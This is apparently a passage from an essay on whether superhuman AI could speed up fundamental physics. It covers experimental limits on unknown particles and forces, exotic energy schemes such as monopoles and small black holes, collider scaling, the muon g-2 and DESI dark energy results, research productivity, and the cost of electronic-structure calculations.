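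Carroll does not claim that physics is nearly finished. He lists dark matter and quantum gravity among the things nobody understands, and he expects physicists to find new particles and forces. He also does not claim to understand complex systems such as superconductors, the weather or the brain. In a reply to critics, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, he compares knowing the underlying laws to knowing the rules of chess, which does not make someone a grandmaster. Atomic physics is an example of how much can remain to be done once the fundamentals are known. Laser cooling and atomic clocks came decades after physicists understood the fundamentals the field needs. William Phillips, who shared a Nobel Prize for cooling atoms with lasers, dates that understanding to about 1930 in *The sounds of science* (2024).

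### Limits on unknown particles

An unknown particle X that could affect ordinary matter would have to interact with electrons or quarks, for example by exchanging some other particle with them. In quantum field theory, the mathematics that describes an electron bouncing off an X also describes an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilating to produce an X and an anti-X. This relationship, called crossing symmetry, means that a collider with enough energy can make any particle that interacts noticeably with ordinary matter.

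An X might leave no track in a detector, but experimenters can look for it indirectly through the Z boson, another carrier of the weak force. The Z decays into pairs of lighter particles. Each additional kind of particle it can decay into shortens its life, which spreads its measured energy over a wider range. Experimenters at CERN measured this spread in the 1990s and expressed the result as a number of neutrino types, of which the Core Theory has three. When physicists began planning the collider used for this measurement, their upper limit was about 6,000 types, according to *The third family of neutrinos* (2018).

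Carroll quotes the result as 2.9840 ± 0.0082, about two standard errors below three, a discrepancy that lasted for twenty years. In *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP* (2019), Janot and Jadach recalculated the process that experimenters had used to count collisions. Together with a correction for a recently discovered effect of the beams on one another, this changed the number to 2.9963 ± 0.0074 and removed the discrepancy. As with Clairaut's Moon, the theory was right and the earlier calculation was not accurate enough. Two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have since measured the Z's invisible decays by another method, and *Integrated Luminosity with 100 ppm Precision* (2025) reports that they support the same conclusion.

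Carroll concludes that no unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interact with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Trillions of neutrinos pass through us every second with almost no effect, so particles that interact even more weakly could hardly affect us.

Particles heavier than 10¹¹ eV might be too heavy for colliders to produce. But if they were common, astronomers would notice their gravity. Carroll calculates from the density of dark matter near the Sun that a litre of space contains at most 3 × 10¹¹/*m* particles of mass *m* on average, with *m* in electronvolts. For particles of 10¹² eV, the limit is about one in every three litres.

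### Limits on unknown forces

A force can be noticeable even when nobody can detect the particles that carry it, as with gravity. A force's range is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ cm divided by the carrier's mass in electronvolts, so a heavier carrier means a shorter range. A carrier of 0.2 eV would give a range of one micrometre, smaller than most living cells.

Experimenters look for such forces by measuring the pull between objects of different composition at short distances. The table gives the approximate upper limits that Carroll reports, converted to show each as both a multiple of gravity and a fraction of the electric force between two protons.

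| Range of the force | Compared with gravity | Compared with the electric force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³⁹ |
| 0.1 mm | 1 | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1 micrometre | 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.1 nm (an atom's width) | 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

Gravity between everyday objects is tiny, so a new force of similar strength would go unnoticed. Limits on new forces are much looser at shorter ranges, and *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (2026) still describes the precision there as poor. A force a billion times stronger than gravity could exist at one micrometre. But the stray electric forces that make it hard to measure would also be much stronger than it in any ordinary material.

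### The pion and technology since 1947

Carroll also writes that the last new particle, force or basic law to find a use in technology was arguably the pion, which Cecil Powell's group at Bristol discovered in 1947. He argues that later technology, including quantum computing, has depended on more skilful use of particles and forces that physicists already knew.

Even the pion proved to be of limited use. Between 1974 and 1994, laboratories in the United States, Canada and Switzerland treated about 1,100 cancer patients with pion beams, but they stopped because the results were not clearly better than those of ordinary radiotherapy.

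There is at least one good counterexample, a basic law discovered after 1947 that has a practical use, though only as a research tool. In 1957 physicists found that the weak force treats left and right differently. As a result, muons, heavier relatives of the electron, come out of pion decays spinning in a known direction, and each muon later tends to emit a positron along its spin. Several laboratories now implant muons in superconductors and battery materials and use them as tiny compasses to map the magnetic fields inside. Physicists have also monitored nuclear reactors by counting the antineutrinos that reactors emit, particles first detected in 1956.

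The claim needs this small correction, but the broad pattern holds. Doctors were using X-rays within months of their discovery, and the discovery of the neutron led to the atomic bomb in 13 years. Nothing comparable has come from the particles found since 1947, although some have been known for more than seventy years. Most decay in far less than a millionth of a second and take an expensive accelerator to produce.

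### Objections to the argument

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, doubts that the present is special. In Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), he suggests that leading minds would have made Carroll's claim at many times in history. The ancient Greeks probably thought they understood the physics of everyday life, and so did physicists after Newton.

Carroll replies that a single everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the known laws would refute him. In 1900 sunshine would have been enough, but nobody can offer such an example now. This seems a good answer to Fortnow's historical point. People have often been overconfident, but their theories did not pass this test.

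The assumptions behind effective field theory are more open to doubt. Carroll himself describes how locality could fail if a force depended on how particles are arranged, so that the particles in a brain would produce it but the same particles in a melon would not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to. Quantum mechanics could also be incomplete for large objects. Physicists have seen molecules of about 2,000 atoms behave as waves, but a human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Neither possibility has been fully tested, but no observation suggests that either is true. An AI could start investigating them with cheap experiments and old data.

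The argument also doesn't cover strong gravity. Carroll's version of the Core Theory applies only where *GM*/(*rc*²) is small, as it is near the Earth. It is about 0.2 for a neutron star and 0.5 at the edge of a black hole. The nearest known black hole is about 1,600 light years away, so this gap hardly affects everyday life, though it could matter to someone who wanted to build a black hole.

### What a determined engineer could reach

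Fortnow also asks whether we could do more in everyday life if we knew more physics, and says that he would certainly use a teleporter. Everyday life in 1900 did not include computer chips. Carroll defines his regime by what people ordinarily experience, which leaves out some of what a determined engineer might build. What could be built matters more than ordinary experience for estimating the powers of a superhuman AI.

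The Core Theory covers far higher energies than present engineering uses. Wilczek expects physicists to learn over the next century to manipulate nuclei as skilfully as they now manipulate atoms, which could allow very dense energy storage. This would require better calculations and tools but no new laws, because it falls within the theory's tested range.

Carroll finds it hard to imagine any technological use for new particles beyond the tested range. What an expert can imagine is weak evidence, though, as Rutherford showed when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Better evidence is that making a heavy particle in a collider takes far more energy than the particle contains. A similar energy comparison ruled out power from Rutherford's protons, but not from neutrons, which can set off a chain reaction.

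A stable heavy particle might be a similar exception. The factor (*E*/Λ)² limits what heavy particles can do only when they are absent and act through brief quantum effects. If a heavy particle with a negative electric charge were present, it would attract nuclei at full strength, however slowly it moved. Carroll argues against such particles on the grounds that they must be rare, but an engineer might need very few to catalyze a reaction, because the reaction doesn't use up the catalyst.

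**Fusion with heavy charged particles.** Muons already catalyze fusion. A muon is 207 times as heavy as an electron, so it orbits much closer to a nucleus and can pull two hydrogen nuclei near enough to fuse. But it lasts only two millionths of a second and causes about 150 fusions, which release less energy than making the muon takes. A longer-lived particle could do better. This idea goes back at least to a 1978 article by George Zweig, cited in *Nuclear fusion catalyzed by doubly charged scalars* (2021).

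*Stau-catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* considers the stau, a hypothetical heavy relative of the electron. Each stau would catalyze about 10,000 fusions before getting stuck to a nucleus. Those fusions would release roughly 10¹⁰ eV, far less than the energy needed to make the stau. For deuterium and tritium, *Stau-catalyzed d-t Nuclear Fusion* (2012) calculates that each stau would have to be freed and reused at least 10¹³ times and live for about 300 days.

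*Long-lived doubly charged scalars in the left-right symmetric model* (2024) proposes particles with two units of charge, which nobody has yet found, as a way around the sticking problem. It says searches on Earth still allow enough of them for practical use if they are heavier than 1.2 × 10¹² eV. This conflicts with Carroll's assumption that experimenters would have noticed any new charged particle long ago. *Production, Collection and Utilization of Very Long-Lived Heavy Charged Leptons* estimates that one particle of this sort would produce a milliwatt at best. A large power station of a billion watts would then need at least a trillion of them, which would weigh two billionths of a gram at 1.2 × 10¹² eV each.

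**Magnetic monopoles.** Every known magnet has two poles. In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that the existence of single poles, or monopoles, would explain why electric charge comes in equal units. Theories that unite the electromagnetic and nuclear forces predict monopoles with a mass of 10²⁴ eV or more. In some of these theories, a proton that meets a monopole can turn into a positron and other light particles, while the monopole survives. Wilczek suggests using this reaction as a source of energy after the stars have burned out. Nearly all the mass of the fuel would become energy, so a kilogram of any material would yield about 1,100 times as much energy as the fission of a kilogram of uranium.

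Nobody knows whether the reaction would be fast enough. Physicists express how likely it is as a target area. *Searches for magnetic monopoles and others stable massive particles* (2019) gives about 10⁻⁵⁸ cm² if the proton has to hit the monopole's tiny core, and 10⁻²⁷ cm² or more if it does not. At 10⁻²⁷ cm², ignoring a correction for slow speeds, a monopole in water would convert about 20 million protons and neutrons a second and give off 3 milliwatts. At 10⁻⁵⁸ cm², it would convert one every 10¹⁶ years.

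A monopole mass of 10²⁴ eV corresponds to only the energy in a teaspoon of petrol, but all of that energy has to go into a single collision. With electric fields of 100 million volts per metre, about the strongest in conventional accelerator designs, each of two colliding beams would need an accelerator one light year long. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, rules out making them with any foreseeable machine. The remaining possibility is to find monopoles left over from the early universe. Experimenters have searched seawater, meteorites and Moon rocks without success, and their best upper limit is about one monopole per 170 kg of material. Even if rock contained that many, an engineer would have to sift some 60 billion tonnes of it to get enough monopoles for one large power station.

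Monopoles are a possible exception to Carroll's view of technology. The law governing them would belong to energies ten trillion times higher than any tested, but its effects could be large at room temperature. A better theorist might work out whether monopoles exist and where they collect, but someone would still have to find them.

**Small black holes.** Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and that smaller ones are hotter. Crane and Westmoreland (2009), in *Are Black Hole Starships Possible*, ask whether this radiation could drive a power station or a spacecraft. A black hole of mass *M* has a radius of 2*GM*/*c*². Its power is roughly proportional to 1/*M*² and its lifetime to *M*³, so it must be light enough to give useful power but heavy enough to last. By their formulas, a black hole of a million tonnes would be about a thousandth the width of a proton,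 give off some 3,000 times as much power as the world now uses, and last about 16 years. Anything that fell in would come out as radiation, so the black hole could run on any kind of matter.

This proposal needs no new law, although it relies on Hawking's calculation, which nobody has tested on a real black hole. Crane and Westmoreland would create the black hole by focusing gamma rays on a point, using a laser with a billion tonnes of active material. The pulse would contain about as much energy as the world uses in 150,000 years. They propose to collect that energy in one year with a solar panel close to the Sun, a few hundred kilometres on each side.

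In quantum theory, an electric field above about 10¹⁸ volts per metre creates large numbers of electrons and positrons, which carry energy away. Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024), in *No black holes from light*, calculated that this loss would prevent light from forming any black hole between 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁸ metres in radius. To overcome the loss and form a black hole of a million tonnes, the laser would need about 10⁶⁶ watts, while the brightest quasars, the most luminous steady objects known, emit 10⁴¹ watts. They concluded that making a black hole from light alone was impossible.

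Don Page found a way round this in *Light Black Holes from Light* (2025). A flat wave of light creates no pairs by itself, however strong it is. Page imagines two such pulses meeting head-on, with opposite electric fields that cancel where the pulses overlap. In principle, a black hole could then form before much energy escaped. He agrees that no foreseeable human activity could achieve this. *Quantization of charged fields in the presence of intense electromagnetic fields* (2025), a later account of the original calculation, no longer calls such black holes impossible, but "highly implausible" in the present-day universe. Page's ingenious idea removed the theoretical objection within a year, but it did not reduce the energy required.

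## Particle physics since the 1970s, with more effort and scarce data

Theorists had written down almost all of the Standard Model by the mid-1970s. Experimenters have now found every particle it predicts and no other fundamental particles. The model is still incomplete, because it does not account for several well-established facts.

The largest gap is dark matter. Galaxies spin too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together, and they bend light more than that matter can explain. The universe seems to contain about five times as much unseen matter as ordinary matter. Candidates range from particles of 10⁻²² eV to black holes with the mass of an asteroid, which are more than 10⁷⁰ times heavier.

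The original Standard Model also gives neutrinos no mass. In 1998 experimenters in Japan showed that neutrinos change from one type into another in flight, which requires them to have mass. At least one type has a mass of 0.05 eV or more, and all have less than a millionth of the electron's mass. Theorists can add these masses to the model in at least two ways, depending on whether a neutrino is its own antiparticle, and experiments have not yet determined which is right.

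Another puzzle is why any matter exists. If the early universe had contained equal amounts of matter and antimatter, they would have annihilated each other. Instead, about one extra particle of matter survived for every billion pairs that annihilated. The Standard Model treats matter and antimatter slightly differently, but the difference is billions of times too small to explain this excess.

No one has a tested quantum theory of gravity either. For two particles colliding with energy *E*, the strength of gravity is roughly (*E*/*E*_P)², where *E*_P is the Planck energy, √(*ħc*⁵/*G*) or 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV, and *ħ* is Planck's constant *h* divided by 2π. Physicists can calculate gravity's quantum effects far below this energy, but their methods fail near it. In Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collisions, at 1.36 × 10¹³ eV, the strength is only about 10⁻³⁰.

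### How large an accelerator would have to be

Amodei thinks superintelligence would help particle physicists mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Even a bigger accelerator would not be enough for quantum gravity.

A circular accelerator uses magnets to bend particles round a ring. A proton moving at nearly the speed of light needs a radius of *E*/(*qcB*), where *q* is its charge and *B* the strength of the magnetic field. With the same magnets, the energy therefore rises in proportion to the size of the ring. The LHC is 27 km round, so reaching the Planck energy would take a ring of

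27 km × (1.2 × 10²⁸)/(1.36 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁶ km,

or about 2,500 light years. A proton would need 2,500 years to go round once.

This ring would not work, because a charged particle radiates energy as it turns, and the loss per lap grows as *E*⁴/*r*. A proton in the LHC loses about 6,000 eV per lap. In the giant ring, both *E* and *r* would be about 9 × 10¹⁴ times larger, so by this formula the loss per lap would be more than 10²⁰ times the proton's whole energy. A straight accelerator avoids this problem, but with fields of 100 million volts per metre, each of its two arms would be about 6,000 light years long. Even if an AI learned to use fields of 10¹⁸ volts per metre, at which empty space starts to produce electrons and positrons, each arm would be 6 million km long, about 16 times the distance to the Moon.

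Physicists hope to build the Future Circular Collider next, a 91 km ring under France and Switzerland. Superinteressante's *Comitê europeu oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas* describes two stages. From about 2045 to 2070, the ring would collide electrons with positrons at up to 3.65 × 10¹¹ eV. That is less than the LHC's energy, but the collisions are cleaner and would show the Higgs boson in much more detail. The ring would then collide protons at 10¹⁴ eV, which is seven times the LHC's energy, but the Planck energy is still some 120 trillion times higher.

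CERN's governing council chose the first stage as its preferred project on 22 May 2026. A final decision should come in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos*. The estimated cost is 15 billion Swiss francs, or nearly 19 billion dollars. CERN wants its member states to pay half and hopes for 3 billion euros from the European Union, according to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*. Private donors have pledged 860 million euros, leaving about 4 billion francs to find. China has put off its decision on a rival 100 km machine until 2030.

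Large colliders can fail for lack of money. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). It would have collided protons at three times the LHC's energy. An AI might design cheaper magnets, but the tunnel accounts for half the construction cost of the European machine's first stage, and governments decide whether to pay. An AI that controlled its own money and construction robots could avoid much of this delay, so the 2070s date is not a physical limit.

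### The Higgs boson and the lack of a next target

Experimenters at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after Peter Higgs and others proposed it. Theorists could not predict its mass, but they knew experimenters would find something at the LHC. Without a Higgs boson or a substitute, the Standard Model gives probabilities greater than one at about 10¹² eV, as Fermi's theory of beta decay does at lower energies. With the Higgs boson, the model remains consistent up to energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. Physicists therefore have no similar argument for where the next discovery lies.

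Theorists have plenty of ideas. In December 2015, two groups at the LHC reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at 7.5 × 10¹¹ eV, a possible sign of a new particle. By the following August, theorists had written about 500 papers to explain the excess. Then more data showed it was a fluke. This episode fits Amodei's description. Better theorists might have written better papers, but they could not have known from the 2015 data whether the particle existed.

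### The muon discrepancy

The history of the muon's magnetism fits his description less well. A muon acts as a tiny magnet, and a number called *g* measures its strength. Paul Dirac's equation predicts that *g* is exactly 2. In 1948, Julian Schwinger calculated that quantum effects raise *g* slightly, making (*g* − 2)/2 about α/2π, or 0.00116, where α ≈ 1/137 measures the strength of electromagnetism. Every kind of particle contributes to this number, including any undiscovered ones. A heavy particle of mass *M* usually adds an amount proportional to *m*²/*M*², where *m* is the muon's mass. Because muons are about 207 times as heavy as electrons, they are about 43,000 times as sensitive to such particles.

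An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, (*g* − 2)/2, and found a value higher than the Standard Model predicted. The gap eventually grew to about 3.5 sigma, meaning 3.5 times the uncertainty. Physicists moved the experiment's magnet, a ring about 14 metres across, to Fermilab near Chicago and improved the experiment. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) reported a value 3.3 sigma above the prediction that agreed closely with Brookhaven's. The final result, announced in June 2025, was 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, 2026).

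By then the discrepancy had disappeared, because theorists had changed the prediction. The hard part of the prediction is the contribution of quarks and gluons, which interact through the strong force. In 2020 an international group of theorists calculated it from measured collisions between electrons and positrons. Their prediction was 2.2 parts per million below the final measurement, a gap of nearly six sigma. But in 2023 a new measurement of those collisions, in Novosibirsk, disagreed with the older ones. In 2025 the group switched to supercomputer calculations that start from the theory of the strong force and treat space and time as a grid of points. The new prediction is 0.33 parts per million below the measurement, within its uncertainty of 0.53.

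For about twenty years, one of the best hints of new particles depended on how accurately physicists could calculate what a known theory predicts. The prediction's uncertainty is now about four times the measurement's, and nobody has explained why the collision data conflict. An AI that improved the calculation or found the error in the old data could make the search for new particles more sensitive without repeating the experiment.

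### Whether dark energy is changing

In 1998 astronomers used exploding stars, or supernovae, to show that the universe's expansion is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes. Its pressure divided by its energy density, a ratio called *w*, is then exactly −1. A common way to test this is to let the ratio vary as

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*),

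where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today, and to see whether the data fit better than with *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), in Arizona, measures distances to millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a ruler to trace the universe's expansion. UC Santa Cruz (2025) noted that the DESI data alone are consistent with constant dark energy. The hint of change appears when astronomers combine them with the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow from the early universe. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports a preference for changing dark energy of 2.6 sigma with the first DESI data in 2024 and 3.1 sigma with the larger set in 2025. Adding other data, including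 supernovae, gave 2.8 to 4.2 sigma. Physicists usually require 5 sigma for a discovery, and Fermilab cautioned in its announcement that many 3-sigma results have faded with more data.

The latest result is slightly weaker. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, found a 2.7 sigma preference for changing dark energy with the microwave background, and 3.2 sigma when they added supernovae. Their new measurement of the universe when it was less than a third of its present size agrees with constant dark energy and is about two sigma from the changing model's prediction. Another reanalysis in August 2026, *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations*, grouped the galaxies differently and still found 3.2 to 3.4 sigma with all three kinds of data.

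Supernova data are the weakest part of the evidence, because small errors in comparing the brightness of near and distant supernovae can look like a change in dark energy. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calculates how accurate that comparison must be. When astronomers recalibrated a set of about 1,800 supernovae, nearly all of which they had used before, their estimate of the amount of matter in the universe moved by about one sigma.

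A separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, released its final results in November 2026. They do not quite fit the standard model of cosmology either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). But in one of the survey's analyses, described in Nordita's *Dark Energy Survey scientists release new analysis of how the universe expands*, a more flexible model of dark energy did not fit significantly better. DESI has finished its planned five-year map, and the first dark energy results from it are expected in 2027, according to SOMMa's *DESI Completes Planned 3D Map of the Universe and Continues Exploring*.

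A confirmed change in dark energy would be the biggest discovery in cosmology since 1998, but it would probably not let anyone do anything new. A cubic kilometre of space contains about half a joule of dark energy, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple half a metre.

### More researchers for each discovery

In 1932, James Chadwick published the discovery of the neutron as sole author. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, several times the number of academic physicists in the world in 1900. Such comparisons suggest diminishing returns to research effort, but the value of a discovery is hard to measure.

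For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (The Atlantic, 2018), Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen surveyed 93 physicists at leading universities. Each compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, and chose the more important one in each pair. From 1,370 such choices, Collison and Nielsen calculated how often a discovery from each decade beat one from another decade. Discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s did best, and later ones did worse, apart from a partial recovery in the 1960s. Because the number of physicists grew enormously over the century, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each unit of effort now produces much less.

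The prize committee had far more work to choose from in the 1980s than in the 1920s, so the winning discoveries should have improved if progress had kept pace with effort. This strengthens the survey's conclusion. But physicists may rate the discovery of the neutron highly partly because people have had longer to build on it. The high scores of the 1920s also come largely from the discovery of quantum mechanics, which nobody could repeat. And the survey stopped at the 1980s because the committee had honoured too little later work, so it left out the discoveries of neutrino mass, the accelerating expansion of the universe and gravitational waves, first detected in 2015.

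Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used economic data instead in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by research effort. Research effort is the number of researchers, which they estimate by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

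The size of these falls depends on measuring output as percentage growth. A chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and billions by 2014, so productivity measured as transistors added per researcher would have risen enormously. None of their cases is in fundamental physics. Still, the two studies use very different methods, and both suggest that adding researchers now brings less progress than it once did. That is good evidence of diminishing returns to effort, though neither study shows a bound.

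### Better researchers instead of more

These results are weaker evidence about superhuman AI than they seem, because having more researchers is different from having better ones. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and only the best idea counts. On average, the best of a thousand ideas is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9. A group that produces a thousand ideas would therefore gain as much from raising their average quality by about 1.6 standard deviations as from becoming a thousand times larger.

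Large groups of people also waste effort. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and those who join a growing field may be less able than those already in it. Each generation has to study longer to reach the frontier, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. An AI that can read the whole literature and copy itself would avoid much of this inefficiency.

Even so, a better mind may get no further without the necessary evidence. The figures on research productivity do not distinguish a shortage of good ideas from a shortage of evidence, so we cannot estimate the benefit of better ideas from those figures alone.

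### Learning more without a bigger machine

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that AI should level off near human ability on many tasks. It gives the analogy of a physics student who reaches the frontier of the field after reading 20 textbooks. She would learn little from another 180, since they mostly repeat what she knows. But physicists also learn things that are not in textbooks by analysing old data in new ways.

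In a recent example from DESI, Adame and colleagues studied light from distant quasars, which passes through clouds of hydrogen on its way to us. If astronomers assume the wrong history of expansion, the pattern of clouds looks stretched or squashed along the line of sight. The standard method measures this distortion only at the length of the sound-wave ruler. Adame and colleagues also used other lengths, as earlier studies had done with older data, and measured the distortion twice as precisely as the standard method could with the same observations. Random errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so for this quantity, using the extra lengths helped as much as having about four times as many observations. Their measurement from three years of data was more precise than DESI's designers had planned to achieve with five.

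Reanalysis is limited because many experiments do not keep all their data. Bunches of protons cross in the LHC tens of millions of times a second, and its detectors save only a few thousand of these events. Since 2024 one of the detectors has used a neural network to pick out unusual collisions without searching for a particular signal. Better selection could record something unexpected in future, but nobody can recover the events already discarded.

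Small, precise experiments can also replace some very large ones. In 2023 physicists in Colorado used trapped molecules to check whether an electron's charge is slightly lopsided. They found no sign of it, which counts against many hypothetical particles of up to about 10¹³ eV, heavier than any the LHC could make. Other physicists watch for the decay of protons, which many theories that unite the forces predict. The expected lifetime of a proton is enormous because it grows as *M*⁴, where *M* is the energy at which the forces unite. But the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan holds 50,000 tonnes of water, with about 10³⁴ protons, and could detect a few of them decaying. It has found no clear case in more than 25 years. Such experiments test theories in which the forces unite at around 10²⁴ eV, roughly a hundred billion times the LHC's energy, and had ruled out the simplest of these theories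 by the 1980s.

Physicists can reject other theories without a new experiment, because the theories contradict themselves. In the Standard Model, the electric charges within each family of particles must add up to zero, or the model's probabilities stop making sense. The first family has a neutrino (0), an electron (−1), an up quark (⅔) and a down quark (−⅓). Each quark comes in three varieties, so the sum is 0 − 1 + 3 × ⅔ − 3 × ⅓ = 0. When experimenters found the bottom quark in 1977, the third family's charges added up to −2. A top quark with a charge of ⅔ would bring the sum to zero, and experimenters found it in 1995. Consistency alone did not determine its mass, but precise measurements of the Z boson had by then given a good estimate.

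String theory, the best-known attempt at quantum gravity, shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz found that consistency allowed only two sets of forces for one broad class of such theories in ten dimensions. But the extra dimensions can curl up in perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each with different physics in the four dimensions we see. Some theorists conjecture that none of these permits dark energy that stays constant forever. A greater intelligence might be able to prove this, which would make DESI's measurements a test of string theory at energies no accelerator can reach.

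### AI results in fundamental theory

AI has already contributed to calculations in this field, including those in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The paper concerns scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. A gluon's spin can point along its motion (plus) or against it (minus). Physicists had long believed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if only one gluon is minus and the rest are plus. The usual argument for this doesn't hold when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, and the paper gives a formula for the amplitude in that case.

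The direct method for *n* gluons involves about *n*! terms, or 3.6 million for ten gluons. The physicists had worked out cases with up to six gluons by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model proved it in about 12 hours. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

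The formula corrected a common belief and may help resolve a puzzle in a simplified version of the theory of gluons. But it follows from a theory physicists have had since the 1970s, and no collider will measure it, because the special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that for more than three particles these amplitudes still vanish in the general case.

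Work on possible new laws has gone less smoothly. In 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper whose main idea, a method for checking whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity, came from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim objected that the method tests for a different property from the one intended. The quantum-gravity preprint written with GPT-6 Astra also divided physicists. Physicists can check the gluon formula by calculating a few more cases, but a new theory of gravity that passes every consistency check may still be wrong about the world.

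## Electrons in materials, a known equation that cannot be solved exactly

Unlike particle physicists, who have more theories than they can test, physicists who study materials have plenty of measurements. They have also known the law that electrons follow since Erwin Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, but they can solve it exactly only for very simple systems. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were "much too complicated to be soluble". He called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much computation. He also wrongly thought that chemists could ignore relativity, which gives gold its colour, but correcting this mistake took no new law because he had published a relativistic equation for the electron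 in 1928.

### Why each extra electron makes the equation harder

For a system of *N* electrons, Schrödinger's equation is *Ĥ*Ψ = *E*Ψ, where *E* is the energy and Ψ is the wavefunction, which describes where the electrons are likely to be. In the units that physicists use for atoms,

*Ĥ* = −½ ∑ ∇*ᵢ*² + ∑ *V*(*rᵢ*) + ∑ 1/|*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*|.

The first sum is the energy of the electrons' motion, the next is their attraction to the nuclei, and the last is the repulsion between every pair of electrons. Physicists could solve the equation for one electron at a time if it weren't for the repulsion, which makes the likely position of each electron depend on the positions of all the others. Ψ must therefore assign a number to every combination of positions.

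Suppose we divide space into *K* points along each dimension. One electron then has *K*³ possible positions, and *N* electrons have *K*^(3*N*) combinations. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only 10 points per dimension, describing their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the electrons did not repel one another, 28,000 numbers would be enough. Electrons of the same spin are interchangeable, so many of the 10⁸⁴ numbers are redundant, but about 10⁶² would remain.

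Better hardware hardly helps with this. The largest supercomputers can hold around 10¹⁵ numbers in memory, enough for five electrons on this grid. A computer with a billion times as much memory would have enough for eight electrons.

### Calculating a band gap

titotal, who works on such calculations professionally, uses them to argue that even a superintelligence would run short of computing power. The example is the band gap, the forbidden range of electron energies in a crystal, which determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. titotal asks how long a computer would need to predict the band gap of any unfamiliar material to within 1%, given only its atoms and their arrangement.

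Physicists avoid the full wavefunction by using approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, relies on a proof by Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn in 1964 that the lowest energy of a system depends only on its electron density ρ, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. That takes *K*³ numbers, however many electrons there are. The energy is the lowest value, over all possible densities, of

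∫*V*ρ + *F*[ρ],

where *F* is the same for every molecule and material. Unfortunately, nobody knows a practical formula for *F*. Physicists can calculate most of it, but they have to approximate a small remainder, the exchange-correlation energy. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. It typically gives band gaps about half as large as the real ones. For silver fluoride, which has a measured gap of 2.8 eV, it predicts a metal with no gap at all.

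A more accurate method, GW, corrects the energy levels that density functional theory gives. An electron in a crystal repels the electrons near it, and the resulting shortage of negative charge around it weakens its repulsion of more distant electrons. GW calculates this weakened repulsion, *W*, and combines it with a function, *G*, that describes how an electron travels through the crystal.

The time for an LDA calculation grows as *N*³ and the time for a standard GW calculation as *N*⁴. titotal assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that GW takes *N* times as long as LDA.

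| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The best GW results that titotal shows, from 2006, are off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, even though all three are simple crystals. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an accuracy of 1%, however long it runs.

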